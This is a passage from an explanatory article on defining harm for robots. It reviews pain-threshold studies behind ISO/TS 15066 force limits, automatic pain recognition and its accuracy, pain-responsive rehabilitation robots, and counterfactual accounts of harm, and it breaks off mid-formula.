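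Behrens and colleagues set out to replace them with measurements. They tested 112 people of working age, 44 women and 68 men, at 28 places on the body. For clamping, an operator turned a crank that pushed a block or foam disc into the body at a millimetre per second. The volunteer pressed a hand-held switch as soon as the pressure became slightly painful, and the rod sprang back. For impacts, the pendulum struck the same place repeatedly, slightly faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop". The threshold lay between the last two blows, so the team recorded the midpoint. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so that they would not tense up before a blow. None of the volunteers was injured.

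The results cast doubt on the Mainz pressures. Behrens and colleagues tested eleven of their volunteers with the same kind of block, and the Mainz thresholds were on average 2.8 times as high as theirs. For the abdominal muscle, Melia and colleagues reported a peak pressure of 335 newtons per square centimetre but a force of only 36 newtons. Behrens and colleagues argue that soft flesh would spread the load over at least a square centimetre, so such a pressure should have come with a force of about 335 newtons. Both sets of pressures are open to question, because the pressure film did not cover the rounded edges of the block and both teams had to estimate the missing values. But Park and colleagues used the same size of block on 90 Korean men and got results much closer to those of Behrens and colleagues.

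In a second Korean study, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, Han, Park and colleagues (2022) tested 40 healthy men in their twenties at 29 places on the body. As the load grew, each man signalled first when pressure became pain and then when he could bear no more or felt that going on might injure him. The table lists, in newtons, their results for clamping with a broad, soft probe alongside ISO's limits and those of Behrens and colleagues.

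| Body part | ISO/TS 15066 limit | Limit proposed by Behrens and colleagues | Pain onset, Han and colleagues | Maximum bearable pain, Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 65 | 40 | 31 | 111 |
| Shoulder joint | 210 | 60 | 44 | 247 |
| Abdominal muscle | 110 | 60 | 32 | 141 |
| Pelvic bone | 180 | 90 | 67 | 174 |
| Deltoid | 150 | 100 | 60 | 301 |
| Thigh muscle | 220 | 140 | 85 | 254 |
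| Shin | 130 | 150 | 99 | 381 |

For most body locations, both studies found that pain starts well below the force ISO allows. On the pelvic bone, ISO's limit is slightly higher than the force at which three quarters of these young men had asked to stop.

In the 2024 trial, Han and colleagues tested impacts by swinging a pendulum of about 13 kg into the deltoids and thighs of 37 men, at speeds from 0.8 to 2 metres per second. Unlike the German team, they left the arm or leg free to move. Their limits for the deltoid were 272 newtons with a cylinder and 168 with a wedge, compared with ISO's 300 and Behrens and colleagues' unrounded 115. For the thigh, their limits were 311 newtons with the cylinder and 255 with the wedge, compared with ISO's 440 and Behrens and colleagues' 204. Two volunteers' thighs reddened where the wedge struck, but nobody bruised.

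The two teams' results differ widely, and the causes are hard to separate. The Korean volunteers were all men and could move with the blow, and the objects that hit them were shaped differently from the other team's. Still, ISO's impact limits are higher than every figure from either team. Han and colleagues describe those limits as thresholds for the onset of injury, while Behrens and colleagues read the specification as forbidding any contact beyond the onset of pain. DGUV's account may explain the disagreement, since it allows either threshold, depending on the collision risk at a particular workplace.

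### Whose pain the limits prevent

ISO's pressure limits, and the new ones proposed by both teams, are set at the 75th percentile of the pressures at which volunteers first felt pain. About three quarters of the volunteers would therefore feel pain at the limit. *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, a trade association's guide, nevertheless describes the specification's central idea as contact without pain or injury.

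The proposed limits protect women less well than men. Behrens and colleagues found evidence that women felt pain at lower loads at more than half the places tested on the body, and they calculated their limits for a workforce that is 70 percent male. For a blunt blow to the deltoid, their fitted curves put the typical pain threshold at about 66 newtons for women and 111 for men. At the proposed limit of 110 newtons, about nine in ten women and half of the men would feel pain. Designers can use the model with a different percentile or mix of men and women, so a factory could set a limit that spared most of its workers pain, but its robots would have to move more slowly.

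Pain thresholds also differ greatly from person to person. In Park and colleagues' tests on the neck muscle, one man reported pain at 24 newtons per square centimetre and another at 447. A single limit for the neck cannot suit both men, and the robot cannot tell which of them it is about to touch.

### Reports stored as numbers

A limit of 110 newtons is based on people's reports of pain, although it looks as objective as the breaking strength of a bone. Volunteers in a study pressed a switch or said "stop", and researchers converted their responses into newtons. An inspector can check a robot against the limit with a force gauge, and the controller can apply it without asking anyone how they feel. The robot uses the volunteers' reports from years earlier to limit the force on whoever is in front of it.

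Volunteers' reports of pain depended on what the researchers asked for. Behrens and colleagues asked when pressure became slightly painful. Park and colleagues told their volunteers to stop at 4 or 5 on a ten-point scale, and described that level as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. The 2022 study aimed for mild pain, using a scale of drawn faces. For the abdominal muscle, the 75th percentile was 91 newtons per square centimetre in Park and colleagues' study and 35 in the 2022 study, although the same university ran both and all the volunteers were men. The studies also differed in their equipment and the ages of their volunteers, so the wording may explain only part of the gap. Both figures can be valid because a pain limit, unlike a breaking strength, depends on how much pain the researchers ask about.

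Doctors advising Behrens and colleagues ruled out tests on the neck muscle because it lies close to nerves that control essential functions, and a blow might disturb those nerves with unpredictable consequences. Pain limits are used because pain comes before damage, but the doctors were not willing to rely on that for the neck. The team instead took the limits for the temple, which came from striking people there with a pendulum, and multiplied them by 1.2, because the Mainz volunteers had tolerated about 1.2 times as much pressure on the neck as on the temple. This gave a proposed limit of 110 newtons for a blow to the neck.

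Han and colleagues were similarly cautious in their 2024 trial. They left out the hand and the pelvis, where a blow might break a protruding bone, and the area around the upper spine, which is especially sensitive to pain. Designers need limits more for fragile body parts like these than for sturdy ones such as the thigh, but the sturdy ones are easier to test on volunteers.

### People missing from the studies

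All these volunteers were healthy adults. Behrens and colleagues accepted people between 16 and 67 and used a medical check to exclude anyone whose condition might cause complications or distort the results. The 2022 study excluded people with conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure, heart disease, asthma or abnormal sensation. These exclusions protected the volunteers, but they also left out many of the people a care robot would handle.

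A child's ribs or an old man's skin may fail at loads that barely bother a healthy adult, and nobody has measured the margin between pain and injury for such people. Age may narrow that margin, because skin becomes easier to damage as people grow old and pain may begin at higher pressures. Park and colleagues found that men over 30 first felt pain at pressures up to about a third higher than younger men did. Their oldest volunteer was 50, so the trend may not continue at older ages, but it gives no reason to assume that frail people will feel pain early enough to avoid injury.

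For someone with reduced sensation, a stored limit is more useful than waiting for a reaction, because it is based on reports from people who could feel the pain. This works as long as the person's tissue is as strong as theirs was, which it may not be, since nerve damage often comes with poor circulation and fragile skin. People with fibromyalgia and similar conditions are more sensitive to pain, so the limit may be far too high for them.

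### Are the limits too strict?

Many of the same researchers think that limits at pain onset are too strict. Behrens and colleagues expect them to make robots slow, and call for a discussion about allowing loads closer to the onset of injury. Han and colleagues went further in 2022 and proposed maximum bearable pain as the limit, which would return the field to Yamada's starting point. They argued that robots could then do more work with little extra risk.

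Their evidence is a follow-up of volunteers who had endured the maximum. A day or two later, some places, mostly the base of the neck and the breastbone, were still sore when a specialist pressed on them, but not otherwise. Few of the men had bruises, and the specialist judged that none needed hospital treatment. The paper's text reports no skin reactions of grade 3 or above, but the caption to its photographs labels some as grade 3.

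These tests are good evidence that a healthy young man can bear slowly increasing pressure up to his pain limit without injury when he controls it with a button. They do not justify letting a machine press a worker that hard. The volunteer knew what was coming and could stop it at any moment, but a worker whose arm is trapped behind a gripper has no warning and no way to stop it. A limit set at maximum bearable pain would also leave little margin before injury. Volunteers reached that level at 2.5 to 5.8 times the force of pain onset, and Behrens and colleagues expect bruises to begin at three times the onset force.

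How often a contact happens is probably a better reason to vary the limit. A draft report from a different committee, which ISO put to a vote in 2025, sets an impact limit of 44 newtons for contacts that may happen at any time and 120 newtons for those that happen to the same person no more than once a day. The higher limit allows some pain and the risk of a minor bruise. For clamping, the limits are 22 and 43 newtons. The draft has a single set of limits for the whole body below the neck, covers only adults, and requires designers to prevent all contact above the shoulders. Its impact limits are far stricter than the 300 newtons ISO/TS 15066 allows for a blow to the upper arm. ISO referred the draft back to the committee in October 2025 and has not yet decided which approach to follow.

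The complaint about slow robots is fair when contact is rare and the worker is healthy, since a brief pain once a month may be acceptable in return for a useful machine. But a limit at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds already allows contact that hurts most people. Anyone who wants to raise it should say openly that the robot will sometimes hurt people, and ask the workers whether they accept that.

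### Humanoids and robots in the home

The limits were written for factories. ISO/TS 15066 does not apply to robots outside industry, although ISO suggests that its principles may be useful elsewhere. The new ISO 10218-2 (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025) excludes consumer products, service robots, healthcare, machines that lift people, and places open to the public. ISO's *Robotics* (2023), a separate document on measuring contact forces, covers service robots in professional use but not those that people buy for their homes. ISO has working groups on the safety of service robots and of industrial robots that must balance to stay upright, including legged ones.

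In the meantime, designers of humanoids borrow the factory limits. *GentleHumanoid* (2025) describes a controller for a humanoid's upper body that caps the force it applies when it hugs someone or holds a balloon. During training, the cap changes every five seconds within a range of 5 to 15 newtons, and the controller receives the current value as an input so that a user can later choose a softer or firmer touch. To check the upper end, the developers calculated the pressure in a worst case where all 15 newtons act on a patch measuring 0.5 by 0.5 centimetres. The result was 60 newtons per square centimetre, half of ISO's limit for the chest.

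Fifteen newtons is about the weight of a litre and a half of water, and it is very gentle when spread over the area of a hand. The worst case is less reassuring than it seems, because the comparison depends on ISO's pressure limits. The same contact would exceed the limit of 50 newtons per square centimetre that Behrens and colleagues propose for sustained pressure on the breastbone.

A cap on how hard the arm pushes also does little to limit the force of a blow. By the spring formula, that force depends on the robot's speed and mass, and a swinging arm can deliver far more than 15 newtons before its controller reacts. An industrial arm bolted to a bench can cut its motors and stay where it is, but a humanoid that does the same may topple onto someone, even if its arms stay within their force limit.

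## Harm as pain that can be read from the person

People's pain thresholds differ widely, and a stored force limit cannot account for this. A robot could instead treat harm as pain that it can read from the person it is touching, through their words, cries, face, posture or movements, or through sensors on their skin.

The same person's pain threshold also changes from day to day. A shoulder that moved freely last week may be inflamed today. A good carer would see the pain in the patient's face or ask her about it. A robot that reads pain can also respond to causes that force limits don't cover, such as an overheated massage pad or a joint bent too far.

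The simplest evidence of pain is what people say. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, a 2026 review, treats people's own reports as the primary way to assess pain. A robot can ask whether something hurts, and it can stop when someone says "stop". But few people want to keep describing their pain while a machine dresses them, and infants and many people with dementia cannot. Researchers have therefore developed automatic pain recognition, software that estimates pain from video, sound or bodily measurements.

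### From recordings to a score

To train a pain classifier, researchers record people while they are in pain and while they are not. They cut the recordings into short windows and label each one, for example "no pain" or "strong pain". Software calculates features of each window, such as how far the eyebrows moved or how much the heart sped up, or a neural network learns its own features from the raw signals. The classifier learns which patterns go with which label. For a new window, it returns the most likely label, often with a probability. A designer can make the robot slow down or stop when the probability of pain passes a threshold.

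Researchers usually test whether a classifier works on new people by training it on every participant but one, testing it on that one, repeating this for each participant and averaging the results. A classifier trained on a person's data may only have learned how that person reacts. Hihn, Eisawy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Few-Shot Learning for Personalised Automated Pain Assessment* that the same painful stimulus can cause different reactions in different people, or no reaction.

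### Scoring a face

Much of the research on faces uses the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks expressions into 44 small movements called action units. According to *Pain Expressions in Dementia*, trained coders rate the intensity of each movement from 0 to 5, and studies have found the system reliable for people with and without dementia.

Prkachin and Solomon combined six of these movements into a pain score. Dai, Broekens and Truong (2019), in *Real-time pain detection in facial expressions for health robotics*, give it as

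PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

AU4 is brow lowering, AU6 cheek raising, AU7 eyelid tightening, AU9 nose wrinkling and AU10 upper lip raising. AU43 is eye closure, scored only as 0 or 1. Taking the larger value in each pair (AU6 and AU7, AU9 and AU10) avoids counting closely related movements twice. The total score runs from 0 to 16.

Suppose a patient lowers her brow at intensity 3, raises her cheeks at 2, tightens her eyelids at 4, wrinkles her nose at 1, raises her upper lip at 2 and closes her eyes. Her pain score is the sum of 3 for the brow, 4 for the higher of cheeks and eyelids, 2 for the higher of nose and lip, and 1 for the closed eyes, which makes 10. When Dai and colleagues trained their software, they counted scores of 3 or more as pain and 0 as no pain, and left out faces with scores in between.

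The formula omits some movements that can accompany pain, so a patient who screams gets no points for her wide-open mouth. *Survey on Pain Detection Using Machine Learning Models* reports that later research added parted lips, a dropped jaw and a stretched mouth to the list of pain-related movements. The review *Pain Cues in People With Dementia* found that opening the mouth and wrinkling the nose were associated with pain in people with dementia, while the evidence on grimacing was mixed.

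A robot also has to measure facial movements without a trained coder, and any measurement error carries over into the pain score. *The Delaware Pain Database* compared a free program called OpenFace with human coders on 100 photographs. The coders agreed with 96 percent of the program's reports of a lowered brow, but only 32 percent of its reports of a raised upper lip.

Facial expressions of pain depend on what causes the pain. In the *Pain E-motion Faces Database (PEMF)*, people showed less cheek raising and nose wrinkling when the pain came from a laser than when it came from pressure. Posed pain faces had more brow lowering and eyelid tightening than genuine ones, so software that performs well on actors may miss pain in patients.

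### Voice, movement and bodily signals

Nurses assess pain from more than the face. The Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia scale, or PAINAD, gives up to two points each for breathing, moans and other sounds of distress, facial expression, body language, and how hard the person is to console. A robot with a microphone and a camera could pick up some of the same signs, and Hihn and colleagues cite attempts to recognise pain in infants from sound. A robot can detect withdrawal more easily, because a person who pulls her arm away changes the force on the gripper holding it.

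Other signals need sensors on the skin. Electrodes can measure skin conductance, which rises as a person sweats. They can also measure the electrical activity of the heart, from which software calculates the heart rate, and of muscles that tense in response to pain. Hihn and colleagues use only skin conductance and the heart signal, because earlier studies had found skin conductance especially informative. These signals do not depend on a clear view of the face, but exertion and fear also change them. Wearing electrodes is reasonable in a physiotherapy session, but someone a robot passes in a corridor is unlikely to have them on.

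### What the datasets count as pain

The table shows how five widely used datasets produced and labelled pain.

| Dataset | People | Source of the pain | What served as the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNBC-McMaster | 25 patients | Existing shoulder pain | The facial pain score of each video frame |
| BioVid | 87 volunteers | Heat for 4 seconds, at four levels, 20 times each | Level of heat |
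| SenseEmotion | 45 volunteers | Heat for 4 seconds, at three levels, 30 times each | Level of heat |
| PainMonit | 52 volunteers | Heat for 10 seconds, at several levels, 8 times each | Level of heat |
| AI4Pain | 65 volunteers | Electrical stimulation of the forearm and hand | Strength of stimulation: none, low or high |

The BioVid researchers set the temperatures between each person's pain threshold and the most that person could tolerate. The AI4Pain team set its low level at the threshold and its high level at the limit of tolerance. These individual settings make "strong pain" more comparable between volunteers than a fixed temperature would.

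These labels measure pain only indirectly. A BioVid label records how much heat the researchers applied, but someone who gets used to the heat may feel less pain by the twentieth time. Coders calculated the UNBC-McMaster frame scores from the face, so a patient in severe pain who kept her face still would be scored as free of pain, and software that gave her the same score would be marked correct.

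Apart from the shoulder patients, these were healthy volunteers, like those behind the force limits, and they knew that the pain would be brief.

### Pain against no pain

Recent results look good when the software only has to tell no pain from the strongest pain. Hihn and colleagues list results from many research groups, all from tests on people whose data was not used in training. The best accuracy is 87.5 percent on the BioVid dataset and 93.6 percent on the PainMonit dataset. Guessing would give 50 percent on either.

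Pain detection becomes much less accurate as the pain gets milder, which is a problem for a robot that should stop when pain begins. Trained without any data from the person being tested, Hihn and colleagues' system distinguished BioVid's strongest heat pain from no pain with 85.8 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 76.2 percent for the next level down, then 67.1 percent, and 61.3 percent for the mildest pain. On SenseEmotion, its accuracy for the mildest pain was 52.5 percent, barely better than chance.

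Grading pain is harder still. On BioVid's five levels, which include no pain, the best published accuracy without training on data from the person being assessed is 39.2 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Video alone does no better than bodily signals. *ReFace* (Gkikas, Fang and colleagues, 2026) divided each face into quarters before analysing it and reached 56 percent on AI4Pain's three levels, where guessing would give 33 percent. This was the highest figure reported under that dataset's standard test, which covers only 12 unseen people.

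Averages also hide large differences between people. On BioVid's easiest task, the accuracy of Hihn and colleagues' system had a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points across individuals. The software works almost perfectly for some people and poorly for others, and a robot cannot determine which kind of person it is touching.

One remedy is to calibrate the software on the individual. Hihn and colleagues gave theirs a few labelled recordings of the person being tested, and its accuracy on BioVid's five levels rose from 35.5 to 40.1 percent. Its accuracy at telling strong pain from none rose by only half a point. More than nine in ten people benefited, but the gains were in the middle levels. The software became worse at recognising the absence of pain, so a robot using it would stop more often when the person was not in pain. Collecting ten recordings at each of the five levels, four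 of them painful, also means hurting the person forty times before the robot starts work, which is hard to justify for a patient who is already in pain.

Even with 86 percent accuracy, a robot would often stop when nobody was in pain. If it checked for pain every five seconds during an hour of painless work, and 14 percent of its checks were wrong, it would stop about 100 times. Waiting for several positive results in a row would prevent some of these stops, but the robot would react later and miss more real pain.

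The bodily signals are already slow. The BioVid windows that Hihn and colleagues classified start four seconds after the heat begins and last 4.5 seconds, so a robot using them would get a result about 8.5 seconds after the pain starts. The heat lasts four seconds and is over by then, so these signals could help only with slow contact, such as a stretch or a massage.

### When the setting changes

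Recognizing pain in a new person is easier for a classifier when that person is filmed in the same laboratory as the training data. Dai and colleagues trained a classifier on the UNBC-McMaster videos and got 85 percent accuracy on other frames from the same dataset. When they tested it live on a laptop camera, it labelled every moving face as in pain. The pain-free faces in the training data were neutral and still, so the classifier had learned to detect movement.

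Dai and colleagues then added thousands of pictures of happy, sad, angry and frightened people as examples of no pain. A neural network trained on the mixture got 99 percent of its pain labels right, but in live trials it labelled every posed pain face as free of pain. They concluded that it had learned the pain expressions of the 25 patients in the dataset rather than pain in general.

A simpler classifier that used only action units did better in live trials, so it was tested on 20 people from BioVid. When a single frame showing pain was enough to classify a clip as pain, it detected 57 percent of the strongest pain and correctly classified 59 percent of the pain-free clips. Requiring five such frames in a row raised the share of pain-free clips it classified correctly to 73 percent, but it then detected only 39 percent of the strongest pain. Many BioVid volunteers had kept their eyes shut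 for most of the experiment, while the shoulder patients closed theirs only to blink or when in pain.

These tests date from 2019, and the methods have improved since then. But a classifier can also fail because of how long the pain lasts. Hihn and colleagues describe a study by Ricken and colleagues, who trained a classifier on brief pain from the X-ITE dataset and applied it to longer-lasting pain. When it used skin conductance to detect pain from heat, it was right 53 percent of the time. Picking out the stretch of each long recording that most resembled brief pain raised this to 60 percent. A massage or stretching robot would have to recognise long, gradual pain.

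### Tools in dementia care

Care homes already use PainChek on a large scale. This phone and tablet app reads the faces of people who cannot reliably describe their pain. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor* analyses 2.1 million PainChek assessments of 89,230 nursing-home residents in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The app scans the face for three seconds and looks for nine movements associated with pain. The carer then answers yes or no to 33 other items about the person's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and body. Each sign present adds a point, and a total of 7 or more out of 42 counts as pain. Most of the evidence comes from the carer, and a face that shows all nine movements scores only 9, which counts as mild pain.

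Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, tested the app on 63 people with dementia in two London hospitals. None of the three works for the company. They compared the app's scores with PAINAD scores and found a correlation of 0.53 at rest and 0.79 after patients had moved, for example from bed to chair. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores rose and fell exactly together. The researcher who filled in PAINAD also completed one of the two PainChek assessments of each patient, which may have made the scores more alike.

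The two tools differed more on whether a patient was in pain at all. At rest, PAINAD indicated pain in 40 percent of patients, while 14 percent of the PainChek ratings indicated any. These figures don't show which tool was more accurate, because most of the patients could not reliably report their own pain.

Sampson and colleagues also checked whether two people using PainChek on the same patient put the pain in the same category. At rest they agreed 78 percent of the time, but most ratings were "no pain", so two people would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.15 at rest and 0.42 after movement. Another statistic, designed for lopsided data, was 0.76 at rest and 0.64 after movement, and Sampson and colleagues judged the agreement substantial. Only 17 of the 120 ratings at rest were above "no pain", so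 the study provides little evidence about whether users agree when a resting patient is in pain.

Studies with ties to the tool's makers are more favourable. *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025), which has two PainChek employees among its five authors, compared the tool with the Abbey Pain Scale, another checklist for observers, in 103 American nursing-home residents. Agreement was 93 percent for no pain, 69 percent for mild pain, 75 percent for moderate pain and 83 percent for severe pain.

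A one-minute checklist that prompts a nurse to look for pain may be a real improvement. But a robot would have to supply the other 33 answers itself, and some of them, such as whether the person's sleep has changed, require knowing the person for a week.

### Robots that respond to pain

Physiotherapy is well suited to this approach because the robot moves slowly and can use the patient's pain to judge how far to go. In some designs, a person still enters the pain level. The ankle device in *Design, control, and computational validation of a mechanically decoupled 3-DOF ankle rehabilitation* has settings for low, medium and high pain, which the therapist selects between sessions or during a pause. The device moves the foot through about 65 percent of its full range at the medium setting and about 33 percent at the high one. The designers suggest that a sensor could later replace the therapist's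 entry.

Ravenberg, Belli and colleagues (2024), in *Creating Discomfort Maps via Hand-held Human Feedback Interface for Robotic Shoulder Physiotherapy*, let the patient report directly. A robot arm moves her shoulder while she holds a button in her free hand, and she presses it further the more discomfort she feels. The system adds each press to a map of shoulder positions. For a press of strength *i*, between 0 and 1, at position *α̂*, the discomfort it records at a nearby position *α* is

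*f*(*α*) = *i* · exp( −½ Σ*ⱼ* [(*αⱼ* − *α̂ⱼ*)/*σⱼ*]² )

The sum runs over the three angles of the shoulder, and each width *σⱼ* grows with the strength of the press. At full strength, the width for raising the arm is 6.25 degrees. The map then shows 100 percent discomfort at the current position, 61 percent with the arm 6.25 degrees higher, and 14 percent at 12.5 degrees higher. If two presses affect the same position, the map keeps the larger value. This is cautious, but a patient who recovers would need a new map because later presses can't lower the old values.

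Ten healthy people tested the system. The ethics committee did not allow the team to cause discomfort, so the volunteers heard beeps that came faster in positions treated as painful, and pressed the button accordingly. The test showed that people can operate the button while a robot moves them, but not how well they would do so in real pain. The robot also followed set paths rather than steering away from the painful regions.

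Dai and colleagues put their face-based classifier on Pepper, a humanoid robot that demonstrated exercises for a frozen shoulder. Pepper's camera supplied three or four frames a second, and the software took a majority vote over the last six, so each decision used up to two seconds of video. When the software detected pain, Pepper spoke words of encouragement. Five people tried the system with posed expressions and said it detected the expressions well. A classification error could do little damage because the robot never touched anyone.

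Other designs use the signal to control the motors. Ramesh Babu, Cloud and colleagues, in *Facial Expressions as a Modality for Fatigue detection in Robot based Rehabilitation*, set out to build a system that adjusts its force when a participant's face shows strain or negative emotion. Ben Abdallah and Bouteraa (2024), in *An Optimized Stimulation Control System for Upper Limb Exoskeleton Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation*, describe a motorised arm brace that also stimulates the patient's muscles with electricity. It estimates pain from the activity of two arm muscles, using fuzzy logic, whose rules use degrees of contraction instead of a sharp cut-off. It then adjusts both the stimulation and the movement. The stimulation itself makes muscles contract, however, so the brace could count that contraction as a sign of pain.

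The most informative test with patients concerns knees that have stiffened after a fracture. To stretch the tissue that has stuck together, a therapist has to bend the knee until it hurts moderately, about 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, but bending it further can injure the joint. Zheng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pain State Classification of Stiff Knee Joint Using Electromyogram*, tried to find this point from the thigh muscles, which tense involuntarily as the bending begins to hurt.

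In a first test with 12 patients, muscle activity rose with pain while a therapist bent the knee. Seven other patients then wore a robotic brace that bent each knee slowly until the patient reported a pain of 3. The brace returned to that angle eight times, holding it for about five seconds each time. Software divided the recordings into quarter-second windows and classified each window as above or below the target pain. The two classification methods were 88 and 89 percent accurate.

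With the first method, the software signalled pain before the knee reached the painful angle in 53 of 56 trials, on average 6.5 degrees early. The second method signalled closer to the painful angle, on average 4.5 degrees early, but was late in four trials instead of three. Zheng and colleagues prefer an early signal because the patient loses only some of the stretch, while a late one risks an injury.

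These figures look better than a robot would achieve with a new patient, for three reasons. First, each classifier was trained on six of a patient's eight trials and tested on the other two, so it was never tested on a new patient. Second, the "pain" windows all came from when the brace held the knee still at its furthest angle, so a classifier might have detected that position rather than the pain. Four healthy people who did the same exercise showed much smaller changes in muscle activity, which is some evidence against this explanation. Third, the software analysed the recordings only after the trials, during which the brace stopped at the angle the patient had chosen by speaking.

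## Harm as being made worse off than in an alternative

A surgeon who removes an inflamed appendix cuts through skin and muscle. The operation injures the patient and may leave her in pain for days, but without it she might have died. A stranger attacking her with a knife could make a very similar wound. A robot that measured only the depth of the cut and the person's pain could not tell the operation from the attack.

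According to the fourth of the six positions, an action harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would have been in some alternative. No injury, force or level of pain is harm in itself. The stabbing harms her because she would otherwise have been unhurt, but the operation does not, since without it her appendix would have burst. Whether she agreed to the operation is a separate question. People who hold this position disagree mainly about which alternative to use.

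Some philosophers define harm without comparing the outcome to an alternative. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) discuss Harman's account, under which someone harms a person by causing him pain, disease, disability or death. They object that "causing" still requires a comparison, because to determine whether a robot caused a death, we have to ask whether the person would have died without the robot. They add that people can become worse off without being badly off, as when a thief takes half of a lottery winner's money.

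A defender of Harman's account could say that the surgeon does harm the patient but is right to do so. A robot would then need another rule for when harm is right, and that rule would have to weigh the same alternatives.

### Comparison with the starting state

The easiest baseline to measure is the state of the world when the robot receives its order. Weld and Etzioni based their planner on it. A person gives the planner a list of conditions, each labeled "dont-disturb" or "restore".

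Let *W*₀ describe the world at the start and *W*ⱼ the world after the *j*th of *n* actions. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every *j* from 1 to *n*,

if *W*₀ ⊨ *Cθ*, then *W*ⱼ ⊨ *Cθ*

The symbol ⊨ means that the description on the left makes the statement on the right true. The *θ* stands for any way of filling in the variables in *C*, so a condition about "every pan" applies to each pan separately. Whatever satisfied the condition at the start must still satisfy it after every step. The robot therefore must not create new violations, though it doesn't have to repair violations that already existed at the start.

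"Restore" is weaker. If *G* is the goal, a plan satisfies restore(*C*) if

if *W*₀ ⊨ *Cθ*, then *W*ₙ ⊨ *Cθ* or *G* ⊨ ¬*Cθ*

A "restore" condition only has to hold again at the end, and it no longer applies if the goal contradicts it. A robot may open a drawer but must close it afterwards, unless someone has asked for it to be open. Orders therefore override "restore" conditions but must yield to "dont-disturb" conditions.

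Suppose a kitchen robot has the dont-disturb condition that every pan is either cool or out of a toddler's reach. Someone asks it to warm the soup, which is at the back of the hob, out of reach. Switching on the hob would also heat an empty pan at the front. Before adding this action to its plan, the planner works out when the effect would break the condition, which is whenever the toddler can reach the front pan. Weld and Etzioni give it four possible repairs:

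- **Disavow.** If the front pan was already hot at the start, the action creates no new violation and the planner can add it.
- **Confront.** The hob heats only what is standing on it, so the robot can take the pan off first.
- **Evade.** The robot can let the pan get hot but make sure that the toddler cannot reach it, for example by closing a gate.
- **Refuse.** The planner can drop the action and look for another way to warm the soup, such as the microwave.

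If no safe plan exists, the robot does not carry out the order. The check is quick because its running time grows only with the number of effects an action has and the length of the condition.

This scheme cannot justify the surgeon's cut. If "the skin is intact" is a dont-disturb condition, the robot may not make the first incision, even if the operation would leave the patient well a week later. If it is a restore condition, the robot may cut as long as it then closes the wound, but it may do so for any goal, even a trivial one. A person has to choose the label in advance, and the planner cannot work out whether the benefit of an operation outweighs the injury.

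Weld and Etzioni also assumed that only the robot changes the world, so the starting state is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But people fall, get sicker and walk into things without the robot doing anything. A planner that made this assumption would predict that a patient with an inflamed appendix would stay alive without treatment. Weld and Etzioni listed the assumption among the problems they had not solved.

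They also considered asking the robot to protect people from dangers it had not created. Each condition would specify whose actions it covered: the robot's, a particular person's, or everyone's. They called a robot "vigilant" if it prevents a person from harming herself, and gave the primitive example of computers that ask whether a user really wants to delete all her files.

Weld and Etzioni expected a general duty of this kind to cause problems. The robot would search endlessly for danger and interfere in the ways described earlier. It also couldn't easily tell when a person had finished what she was doing, so in a kitchen it might put away the knife while the cook was still chopping. They guessed that people would find such a machine extremely annoying.

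### Comparison among the robot's options

A robot can instead compare the outcomes of the actions open to it. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a robot with a "consequence engine", a simulator in its control system that predicts what will happen to the robot and anyone nearby after each possible action. Another part of the program scores the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

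In their example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls in |

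If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action least dangerous to the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, because a low-speed collision is less dangerous to her than the fall. The same comparison would allow the surgeon's cut.

Under this rule, the robot scores standing still like any other action, so it has a duty to rescue, which is what worried Weld and Etzioni. This duty was manageable in the experiment because there was only one hazard and the programmers had told the robot where it was.

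Winfield and colleagues tested the rule with robots about the size of a hockey puck and a "hole" that existed only in software. One robot acted as the rescuer, and another, which could not detect the hole, stood in for the person. Every half second, the rescuer's program simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible actions. The rescuer headed off the other robot in every trial by getting close enough to make it swerve.

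The team then added a second robot in the role of a person, so that two were heading for the hole at once. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, explains from the videos that in the 14 failures the rescuer set off towards one, almost immediately detected the danger to the other, changed course and reached neither in time.

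Deng (2015) writes in *The Robot's Dilemma* that fixing this would take extra rules about whom to save, and that people do not agree on those rules. Winfield deliberately left such a rule out, partly because he thought ethicists should write it. But much of the failure has little to do with ethics. The robot had time to save one of the two, so it would probably have done better by picking one at random and keeping to its choice.

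The scores are a bigger difficulty. The consequence engine predicts a collision, but a designer gave collisions a score of 4. An article on Robohub describes the engine as a governor that blocks actions it evaluates as bad, where "bad" can mean unsafe, unethical or forbidden by a standard, depending on what the designer wants. The ten-second horizon matters too, since a bedridden patient's pressure sore develops over hours.

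Ranking the options also leaves out who or what caused an injury. A robot that pushes someone into the hole and one that fails to stop her from walking into it both produce a 10, though most people see a large difference between the two.

### Comparison with what would have happened

Richens and colleagues start from what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account. An action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it. They turned this into a formula in which the comparison is with a default action *ā*, such as giving no treatment. If the robot takes action *a* in circumstances *x* and the outcome is *y*, the harm is

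*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y*_ā = *y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*) · max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

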